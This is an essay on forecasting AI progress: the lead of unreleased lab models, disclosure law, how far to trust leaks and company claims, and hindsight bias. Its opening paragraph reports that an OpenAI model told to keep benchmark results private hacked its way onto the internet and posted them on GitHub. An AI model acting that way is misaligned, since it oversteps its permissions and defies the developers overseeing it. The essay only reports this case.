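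Public information about unreleased models can be patchy, as OpenAI's mathematics model shows. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model became famous for its mathematical ability in May, while the public had no access to it. OpenAI had told it to keep some benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The company disclosed this at least 10 weeks later. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* had described another OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition but was still months from release. It argued that companies increasingly keep internal models that are "considerably ahead" of public ones.

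The most direct check, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), found a smaller gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR found none that was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. Someone who read the published results would therefore have been roughly three months behind at most. But METR made this check before Anthropic trained Model 2, and the lags later in 2026 suggest that the gap has stopped shrinking.

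Even a released model may also be more capable inside the company that made it, because models generally do better on hard problems when run with more computing power. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted on thezvi, guessed that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

### Why the lag shrank and could grow again

Shlegeris attributes the shorter lags to competition. OpenAI has lost much of the lead it had when ChatGPT appeared, and he doubts that it could still hold back its best model for seven months. But if one company pulled clearly ahead, especially by using its own models to speed up its research, it would be under less pressure to release those models.

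For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers pointed out that chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

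The main argument on the other side is also financial. Labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", one startup founder said, and investors want to see revenue. Another interviewee suggested a compromise in which a company keeps its largest model and sells cheaper ones trained on its output. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 agreed to take part. Some of them had published on AI that improves itself, so the group probably takes the idea more seriously than the field as a whole.

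Companies seem to be using more of their computing power internally. According to Transformer, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share it devotes to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That doesn't prove that OpenAI is holding models back for longer, but it does mean that the company's own research loses more for each chip used to serve customers.

The gap in ability between unreleased and public models can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after finishing it, and then its rate of progress doubles. Outsiders are still three months behind, but those three months now cover as much progress as six months did before.

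### Could an acceleration stay secret?

If a company kept its best models to itself and they did most of its research, progress might speed up a great deal before outsiders noticed. A company that delegates its research to AIs needs fewer employees who could leak the news, which weakens the usual objection that hundreds of people would know and somebody would talk. The company can also monitor everything its AIs do, erase their memories, and use them to watch the remaining staff.

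Outsiders might not recognise the evidence they did see. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments. The company could keep selling weaker models, so its revenue wouldn't have to collapse. If an employee posted that the acceleration had begun, many readers would take it for more hype. If the most important part of the acceleration lasted only a few months, it could be over before anyone confirmed the story.

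Complete secrecy still seems unlikely. Companies have to persuade investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, which is easier when they have impressive results to show. They may need customers' feedback to improve their models, and foreign intelligence agencies have strong reasons to look for a breakthrough. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also expected leaks and boasting to reveal companies' progress.

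Partial secrecy is more plausible, because outsiders have already had trouble seeing an acceleration. As Mowshowitz noted on thezvi, anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in late 2026 could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled that out. Anthropic was not hiding the speed-up, since it had published its own estimates, but outsiders could not confirm those estimates from public models alone.

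A forecaster can allow for a large hidden lead without changing her forecast much. If she gives a 95% chance to a lead of three months and a 5% chance to a lead of a year, her average lead is 3.45 months, about two weeks longer than if she had assumed three months. Good evidence that the lead was a year would bring her forecast date forward by almost nine months.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

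The United States has no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose alarming new capabilities, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026. California has gone further with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

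Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office runs a confidential online portal for these summaries. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the incident is of a particular kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

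An official reading a summary might infer that a company has a powerful unreleased model. But SB 53 does not require the company to include test scores, the date it finished training, or how much AI is speeding up its research, so an accurate summary of its risks could omit all the numbers a forecaster needs.

She would not get to read the summary anyway, because the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to Transformer, one AI science adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies fought it.

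Companies must publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others, and giving it to an outside group mainly for testing does not count. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about serious safety incidents each year, but it does not have to publish the internal-use summaries. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but gives them no similar protection for telling the press. A lack of disclosures under California's law is therefore very weak evidence that labs have no unreleased models far ahead of their public ones.

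Other governments are adding rules, but so far these do little more to help forecasters. Transformer reports that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use, although the state's regulator could specify what companies must report. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that in Europe, companies may have duties even for models they never release. The EU's code of practice asks companies to describe how they use a model to develop others.

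*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report internal models' scores on tests of AI research and programming at each major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Companies would also report the share of their internal computing that goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, and how their abilities differ from those of public models. To limit the exposure of trade secrets, the most sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted auditors. With regular scores, a forecaster could measure internal models' lead over public ones instead of guessing it. However, Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up.

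Some of this may become policy. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists AI that fully automates its own development among the problems California still has to address.

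### From a longer lead to an earlier date

When a forecaster does get good information about a lead, the conversion is simple:

new date = old date − (actual lead − assumed lead)

If a forecaster learns that a lab is *m* months further along than she thought, her date for a milestone moves about *m* months earlier. For example, if she had assumed that the lab's unreleased models were three months ahead of public ones and learns from a reliable audit that the lead is five, her date for AC moves from March 2030 to January 2030. Her 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile all move by roughly the same amount, because the lab has the head start in every scenario. If the source is a rumour and she trusts it only enough to accept 36% of the surprise, she should move her dates by about three weeks instead of two months.

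The leads seen so far are too short to justify large revisions by themselves. Even someone who had assumed no lead, and then learned of one as long as o1's lag, would move her forecast by only ten months. To move it by several years, she would need a reason to think the rate of progress has changed.

Subtracting a lab's lead from a forecast gives the wrong answer if the lab's rate of progress has changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AC is 36 months away and then learns that the lab is two months further along than she thought. If the lab got a one-off head start, 34 months remain. If it is ahead because its rate of progress has doubled, and the new rate lasts, only 17 remain. A single impressive model could fit either explanation, but the scores and completion dates of the next two or three would help her tell which is right.

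## How much weight a leak, a rumour or a company's claim deserves

A forecaster who hears that a lab is five months ahead, or that its rate of progress has doubled, still has to decide whether to believe it. She can use the formula for K in the discussion of surprise to work out how far to trust a reported number. But many leaks contain no number, only a claim that something happened inside a lab. For these leaks, she has to judge how much the event would change her forecast and, separately, how strongly the report suggests that the event took place.

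### A report is weaker evidence than the event

Suppose somebody posts that a lab's internal model has found, without human help, a training method that halves the cost of the next model. The forecaster is back at her original 25% for the fast scenario. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab would have got this far by now in the fast scenario and a 10% chance in the slow one, so the event has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she had watched it happen, her odds would go from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%.

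All she has seen is a post. She guesses that if the event is real, there is a 60% chance that somebody would have posted about it by now. If it isn't real, she thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody would have posted it anyway. In each scenario, she adds up the two ways in which the post could have come about:

P(report | fast) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

P(report | slow) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24

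The post has a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, so her probability for the fast scenario rises to 33% and her median moves from September 2035 to the start of 2034. If she had treated the post as the event itself, her median would have moved to October 2028.

In general, let *a* be the chance of the event in the fast scenario, *b* its chance in the slow one, and *r* the true-report rate divided by the false-report rate (here 60/20, or 3). Then

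likelihood ratio of the report = (r × a + 1 − a) / (r × b + 1 − b)

The table shows what happens as false posts become rarer, if the chance of a post about a real event stays at 60%.

| Chance of a post if the event isn't real | Probability that the event is real, given the post | Likelihood ratio of the post | Probability of the fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 39% | 1.5 | 33% |
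| 5% | 72% | 2.6 | 46% |
| 1% | 93% | 3.6 | 54% |
| 0% | 100% | 4 | 57% |

Better coverage of real events helps less. If leakers reported every one, raising the 60% to 100%, the ratio in the second row would rise only from 1.5 to 1.9. The forecaster will usually learn more by asking how often such posts appear when nothing has happened.

The calculation assumes that once she knows whether the model really found the method, whether a post appeared gives her no further evidence about which scenario she is in. That assumption can be wrong, because labs in the slow scenario might be short of good news and keener to exaggerate. If the chance of a false post were 30% in the slow scenario and still 20% in the fast one, the ratio would drop to 0.36/0.33, or about 1.1.

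Under the same assumption, if the lab later confirms the story, she should go back to her original odds and multiply them by 4, because the confirmed event makes the post irrelevant. If she multiplies by 1.5 for the post and then by 4 for the confirmation, she ends up at 67% instead of 57%.

### What produces false reports

Vague wording makes a false report hard to distinguish from a true one. If an employee posts that "something big" is coming, almost any release will seem to confirm it. Even a true report is weak evidence about timelines, because big releases happen in both the fast and slow scenarios. If a forecaster gives such a release a 95% chance in the fast scenario and 90% in the slow one, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.06, however honest the employee is.

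Some people who report a lab's progress gain from being believed. An executive may be raising money or trying to recruit researchers who want to work at the leading lab, and a leaker may want followers. A company may also have reason to understate what its model can do, for example if it would face stricter rules should the model turn out to be dangerous.

Selection can produce false reports even if everybody is honest. Suppose 20 people see an ambiguous result and each has a 2% chance of misreading it as a breakthrough and posting about it. The chance that at least one of them does is 33%. The forecaster sees only that post, because the others had nothing exciting to report, so the false-report rate she needs is the whole group's 33% rather than one person's 2%.

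Retelling adds more errors. If each of three people who pass on a story has a 10% chance of reporting a hope as a result, there is about a 27% chance that the last listener hears it as a result.

A source may also misrepresent, or misunderstand, how reliable it is. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who receives a signal along with a description of how likely the source is to send it in each state of the world. If she trusts the description completely, only the ratio between those likelihoods matters to her. If she trusts it only to a degree τ, she updates as though the chance of the signal were

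τ × stated chance + (1 − τ) × suspected chance

where the suspected chance is how often she thinks the signal would appear if the description were wrong. Noor and Yang prove that anyone who keeps the other rules of Bayesian updating, but lets the rarity of a signal matter, must behave as this formula describes.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a leaker is reliable. If he isn't, she thinks he would post this sort of claim 20% of the time in either scenario.

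| Stated chance of the post, fast and slow | Stated ratio | Ratio after allowing for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 4% and 1% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.4% and 0.1% | 4 | 1.06 |

The rarer an honest post of this kind would be, the more likely it is that one a reader sees came from a dishonest leaker. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. This is a good reason to discount an extraordinary claim more heavily than an ordinary one from the same account.

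Distrust also helps explain why people disagree about leaks. In the first example, the forecaster thought the event 39% likely after reading the post. Someone who began with 75% on the fast scenario and had the same opinion of the leaker would think the event 59% likely. If both then judge the leaker by whether his story seems true, they will come to disagree about him too. In Noor and Yang's model, a form of confirmation bias arises even though the person always follows Bayes' rule.

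### How often merger rumours come true

Nobody seems to have kept a long, systematic record of AI leaks and their outcomes. Finance has something close to one for takeover rumours. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, traced these back to the newspaper articles that first reported them and checked what happened next.

Of 501 takeover rumours reported in the press from 2000 to 2011, 167 (33%) were followed by a public bid for the target company within a year. Only 15.8% came true within a month, and only 8.4% did so and also named the right bidder. These figures may understate how often the journalists were right, since some companies could have held real talks that collapsed before anyone announced a bid.

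On the day of the article, the target's share price rose by an average of 4.3% relative to the market. It then lost 1.4 points of that gain over the next ten trading days, which suggests that investors had believed the average rumour too readily. They could partly tell true rumours from false ones, since prices rose by 6.9% when the rumour later came true and by 3.0% when it didn't.

Ahern and Sosyura also looked for signs that would have helped investors do better. Rumours were more likely to come true if the article gave a takeover price, listed possible bidders or described talks already under way, and less likely if the journalist used many words such as "maybe" and "appears". Older reporters, those with journalism degrees and those who specialised in the target's industry were more accurate. The newspaper's age and circulation made no clear difference.

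Rumours about well-known companies were less likely to come true. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the company did not have one of the world's most valuable brands. Newspapers have more to gain from a doubtful story when readers know the company, and the same is presumably true of accounts that post about OpenAI and Anthropic.

A source's anonymity did not predict whether the rumour was true, though about 92% of the rumours had anonymous sources, which left few with named sources for comparison. Prices still rose more after anonymously sourced rumours, perhaps because investors took anonymity as a sign of inside knowledge.

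A rumour with a one in three chance of being true can still be useful evidence. Suppose 5% of such companies would receive a bid in an ordinary year. The rumour then raises the odds of a bid from 1:19 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. An equally reliable AI report would have a ratio of 2.4 in the forecaster's example, well above her 1.5. But the 5% is only an illustration. Target prices had typically risen by about 3% in the weeks before the article, so some traders probably expected a bid already. If the chance beforehand was 15%, the rumour's ratio falls below 3.

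AI leaks are probably less reliable than merger rumours in newspapers, because many never pass through an editor or a specialist reporter. They are also harder to check afterwards, because a lab may never say whether an experiment worked, while a takeover bid is made in public.

### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence services ask analysts to judge a source separately from what it reports. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO forces also use, an analyst grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst cannot judge. An implausible story from an employee with a good record might get B5. A claim from an unknown account would get F1 if independent sources had confirmed it.

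In practice, analysts find it hard to grade the source and the information separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined American army reports in 1968 and found that the great majority carried matching grades, such as A with 1 or B with 2. When Michael Samet asked army officers in 1975 to turn the grades into probabilities, they disagreed widely about what the same grade meant. A forecaster who writes "60% if real, 20% if not" at least shows other people what she is assuming.

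The content grade causes a further problem because analysts base it partly on how well a claim fits what they already believe. A forecaster who marks a report down for being surprising, and then multiplies by low starting odds, counts her scepticism twice. The grades also favour claims that agree with conventional opinion, which makes it harder to learn from leaks that conventional opinion is wrong.

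The source grade is more useful if she keeps a separate tally for each kind of claim. The leaker "leo", whom Axios calls reliable, may have a good record on release dates. But someone who can see a model's name in a company's software may know nothing about how it performs on research, so that record is poor evidence about breakthroughs. She should also count the claims that took no inside knowledge to get right, such as a prediction that OpenAI will release a new model this quarter.

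### Q* and what came of it

In November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story, which RNZ published as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), relied on two anonymous sources. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment.

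The evidence for the story's claims varied a great deal. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged, in a message to staff, that a project called Q* and a letter existed. The source also said Q* could solve grade-school maths problems, but Reuters could not verify this. One person said that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Reuters didn't learn which dangers the letter described.

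The one concrete ability in the story, solving grade-school mathematics problems, was unimpressive by itself. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* explains that OpenAI had already published research on such problems, in which one model wrote 100 answers to each and a second model picked the best. By May 2023 its researchers had moved on to harder problems. The story was news because the researchers were optimistic about where the new method would lead.

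That optimism proved largely justified when OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 pauses to work through the problem out of the user's sight (Fortune, 2024). Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* rated it "head and shoulders" above every other language model on the market at reasoning puzzles, and credited reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful answers. But o1 was not AGI, and it still failed on some hard problems.

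The supposed link with Altman's dismissal has held up less well. Reuters' sources had called the letter one factor among many, which the headline left out. In 2026 the former board member Helen Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

A forecaster in November 2023 could have split the story in the same way. Suppose the event was that OpenAI had found a method that would greatly improve reasoning, and she gave it a 40% chance in the fast scenario and 20% in the slow one. With anonymous sources and no document, she might have thought the story three times as likely if the event was real. The story would then be about 1.3 times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, which would raise her probability of the fast scenario from 25% to 30%. When o1 confirmed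 the event ten months later, she would have replaced the 1.3 with the full ratio of 2, which gives 40%. The leak therefore justified 5 points of the 15-point update, and the other 10 should have waited for o1.

OpenAI's o1 also doesn't show that anonymous leaks from the company are reliable. People remember the Q* rumour because something came of it, but nobody keeps a list of the forgotten rumours from the same year.

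### The Claude Mythos drafts

The leak about Claude Mythos in March 2026 was far better documented. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. The software behind its blog made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting. Two outside security researchers located and reviewed a draft announcement of a new model among the files.

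Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date". It described the files as early drafts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds that the announcement had two versions, which differed only in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara, though one subtitle still had the wrong name.

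After the confirmation, nobody had much reason to doubt that Anthropic had written the drafts, but they still contained a company's claims about its own product, in a text meant for its launch. Anthropic wrote that the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and that it was far ahead of any other model in cyber abilities. The drafts, as Fortune described them, gave no scores that a forecaster could use to check these claims.

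The first outside tests supported a good part of the company's claim. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

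For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

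Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding weaknesses. In May, 21 organisations with access to it reported serious vulnerabilities at 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

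So Anthropic's wording was roughly right about one cyber skill and unproven about another. Neither finding is much evidence about when AI will take over AI research. To judge that, a forecaster needed to know whether Anthropic's general rate of progress had changed. On Anthropic's own index, AECI, the rate had risen by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the faster period. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for the time elapsed and the model's greater size, though he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself.

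Anthropic published its test results on 7 April, 12 days after the leak. A forecaster who had ignored the drafts would have had a slightly outdated forecast until then. With Q*, she would have waited ten months for comparable evidence, so trying to learn something from that leak was worth more effort.

### When staff report their own speed-up

Company figures on how much AI helps with research often come from asking employees, whose answers can be badly wrong. For a randomised trial in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

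A task that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80, so they overstated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. They were not selling anything, and nobody has suggested that they were insincere.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. When METR ran a second round with newer tools, it estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the cases where it would have helped most. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

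Anthropic's staff polls are open to the same error. The fourfold speed-up mentioned earlier comes from a Slack poll that drew 130 answers from employees who volunteered and picked from fixed options. Anthropic warned that such quick reactions don't give reliable figures. If its staff overstated their speed as much as METR's programmers did, the fourfold speed-up would shrink to about 2.7 times. That correction is crude, because the two groups used very different tools on different work.

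A change between two polls is more reliable than either figure alone. If people overstate their speed by the same factor in both polls, the error cancels out, and the rise from 1.25 to 4 is a real 3.2-fold increase. But the factor may have changed. Employees who hand over more of their work to AI also take on tasks they would never have attempted before, and they can't easily say how long those would have taken without AI.

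Another staff survey was probably biased in the opposite direction. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report than the one on its July models. In that earlier report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

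The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any number.

The survey's wording also suggested which result Anthropic expected. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a more worrying answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR noted that one of the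 five had never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of those conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a whole field of research.

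How much a forecaster should discount a company's claim for hype depends on where the company makes it. A company has reasons to find its model more capable in a pitch to investors and less capable in a risk report, where a more alarming result would oblige it to take more precautions. An admission in a risk report that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore stronger evidence of rapid progress than the same statement in a pitch.

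### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is harder to judge than a leak, since nobody disputes that the company made it. Greenblatt examined the prediction for Redwood Research in autumn 2025. He first tried to establish how confident Anthropic was, and found that the company had officially worded the prediction in several ways.

| Where it appeared | What Anthropic or its chief executive wrote |
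|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | It "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |

The blog post attributed its version to Amodei's essay, although Amodei had written something much weaker, so the claim grew stronger in the retelling even within a single company. "Could" is compatible with a 10% chance, while "expect" suggests more than 50%. Greenblatt thought about 50% was a fair reading, partly because the submission also stated that powerful AI would arrive before the presidential term ends in January 2029. His own estimate for early 2027 was about 6%.

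Amodei had already made a prediction in March 2025 that Greenblatt could check sooner, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt believed AI had not reached 90% on schedule, though he found the matter somewhat complicated. He also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff were reporting a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

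Since Anthropic had published no other milestones for early 2026, Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what should happen before then. He compressed the scenario *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On this schedule, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and would fully automate their work by December. Greenblatt expected them to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

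He also wrote that if engineers were about 3 times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would give full automation of AI research a 20% chance by the end of April 2027 and move his median to around mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its mistake and adopt longer timelines.

Anthropic's staff have since estimated speed-ups well above his forecast, which put them ahead of even the compressed schedule in the spring of 2026. But Greenblatt's milestones are about engineers' actual speed-up, and METR's trial shows why an employee's impression is a weak test of that. The prediction itself is still unresolved. Greenblatt proposed calling it false if AI is obviously incapable of automating AI research, or most remote white-collar work, by the start of July 2027.

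### What sincere belief is worth

People often dismiss an AI company's forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon because the company would make that forecast whether or not it was true. If that were strictly true, a forecaster should ignore the claim and leave her timeline unchanged. She should lengthen her timeline only if she thinks companies are more likely to predict powerful AI soon when it is far away than when it is near.

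And it is probably not strictly true, since some employees would presumably speak differently if their lab's experiments were failing. Suppose staff have a 30% chance of wrongly reporting the new training method in the fast scenario, where a lab is full of promising results, and a 20% chance in the slow scenario. The report's ratio then rises from 1.5 to 1.75, because even a false report is evidence that much is going well at the lab.

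The main reason to keep the ratio low is that people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. If an engineer held her view before she was hired, outsiders can't learn anything from it about what she has seen since. Her view is more informative if it differs from her employer's or if she has changed her mind, especially if she used to be a sceptic.

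Outsiders also need to know how many insiders share a belief. Apart from co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic whose timelines were as short as the company's official one. He did think many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. The company's date was therefore better evidence of what two well-informed people believed than of a consensus among its researchers.

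## How to check whether a forecast already includes the news

A forecaster who has decided how far to trust a report can still count it twice. If it repeats figures she read in the spring, her forecast may already include them. She can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a report as priced in because, once she has read it, she feels she knew it all along. A check in five steps guards against both:

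1. Find her last dated forecast.
2. Write down what she would have predicted the report to say, if possible before reading it.
3. Find the date when each claim in the report first appeared in public.
4. Trace each claim back to whoever observed it, and group the claims that share a source.
5. Look at where other forecasts and market prices stood before and after the report.

Suppose a forecaster made her last forecast on 1 June, and in October a newspaper publishes a long article about progress inside a lab. She might fill in a table like this one.

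| Claim in the article | First public appearance | Original source | In her June forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say AI makes them four times as fast | April | The lab's staff poll | Yes, her notes mention the poll |
| A new internal model is far better at research | September | One anonymous post | No |
| "Several reports" describe a breakthrough in training | September | The same post | No |
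| The model finished a two-week project unaided | October | An outside researcher who watched it | No |
| AI wrote most of the lab's code last year | March | The lab's blog | No, she had missed it |

The article makes five claims, but they give her only three new pieces of evidence: the anonymous post, the researcher's account and the lab's figure for code. The figure for code had been public for seven months, but it still counts as new because she made her forecast without it. A claim published in July would also be missing from her forecast, even if it seemed old by October.

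### Starting from a dated forecast

She needs a date on her forecast to tell which claims came out before it. She also needs to have recorded which milestone she was forecasting and whether her number was a median or something else. It also helps to keep a short list of the evidence she used, since a claim can be public for months without reaching her, as in the table's last row. If she has changed her mind since her last forecast, she should write a new one before she opens the report.

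Other people's last forecasts are harder to find. FutureSearch (2026) charts how individual forecasters have moved their dates for AGI. It found that most of the famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them. The chart applies one definition of AGI to every forecast: the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters, so anyone using the chart should check the original forecast before comparing it with a report.

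### Why memory cannot replace a record

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to repeat their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Then they asked which of the events had happened.

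About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% two weeks after the prediction and 84% after three to six months. The bias was weaker for events that students believed had not happened, with 57% tending to remember giving those lower probabilities than they had.

As a result, the students forgot how often the trips had surprised them. Of the events they had originally given a 5% chance, they believed 16% had happened. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this would stop people from learning. A forecaster who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to be readier for 50% events, and then be surprised again when another event she gave 30% happens.

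The researchers also asked some students who had made no predictions to estimate what they would have said before the trips, and found much the same bias. Having made a forecast therefore did little to protect the other students from the bias, so a forecaster's earlier number helps her only if she wrote it down and looks it up.

A similar bias affects people who read reports. In a chapter on hindsight, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes experiments in which about 320 people answered factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias. One group then received new questions with the correct answers marked and was asked to respond as if they had not seen the answers. On 19 of 25 questions in one run and 20 of 25 in another, they gave the correct answer a higher probability than they plausibly would have without help. They underestimated how much they had learned from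 the answers. In related experiments, people could not compensate for the bias even when researchers warned them about it and told them to do so.

A forecaster should write down what she expects a report to contain as soon as she learns that it exists and before she reads it. Her prediction should include a number and a range, such as a speed-up of 1.6 times, probably between 1.3 and 2, because almost any report would fit a prediction that "AI is speeding up research".

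Often a forecaster will see the headline before she has written down what she expected. She can then reconstruct her expectation from the record instead of her memory, by starting from the lab's last published figure and extending the earlier trend to the date of the report. She could also ask a well-informed friend who hasn't seen the news what they would expect.

The CIA chapter recommends that readers also ask, "If this report had told me the opposite, would I have believed it?" Suppose an audit finds that a lab's progress has doubled in speed. If the forecaster could also have read that the speed was unchanged and thought it was about what she expected, her forecast did not already include the doubling. The chapter presents the question as possibly helpful, but cites no experiment showing that it is.

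### Old news that moved prices

Hindsight makes new information seem old, so people underreact to it. But people can also overreact to information that really is old, and the best evidence for this comes from the stock market.

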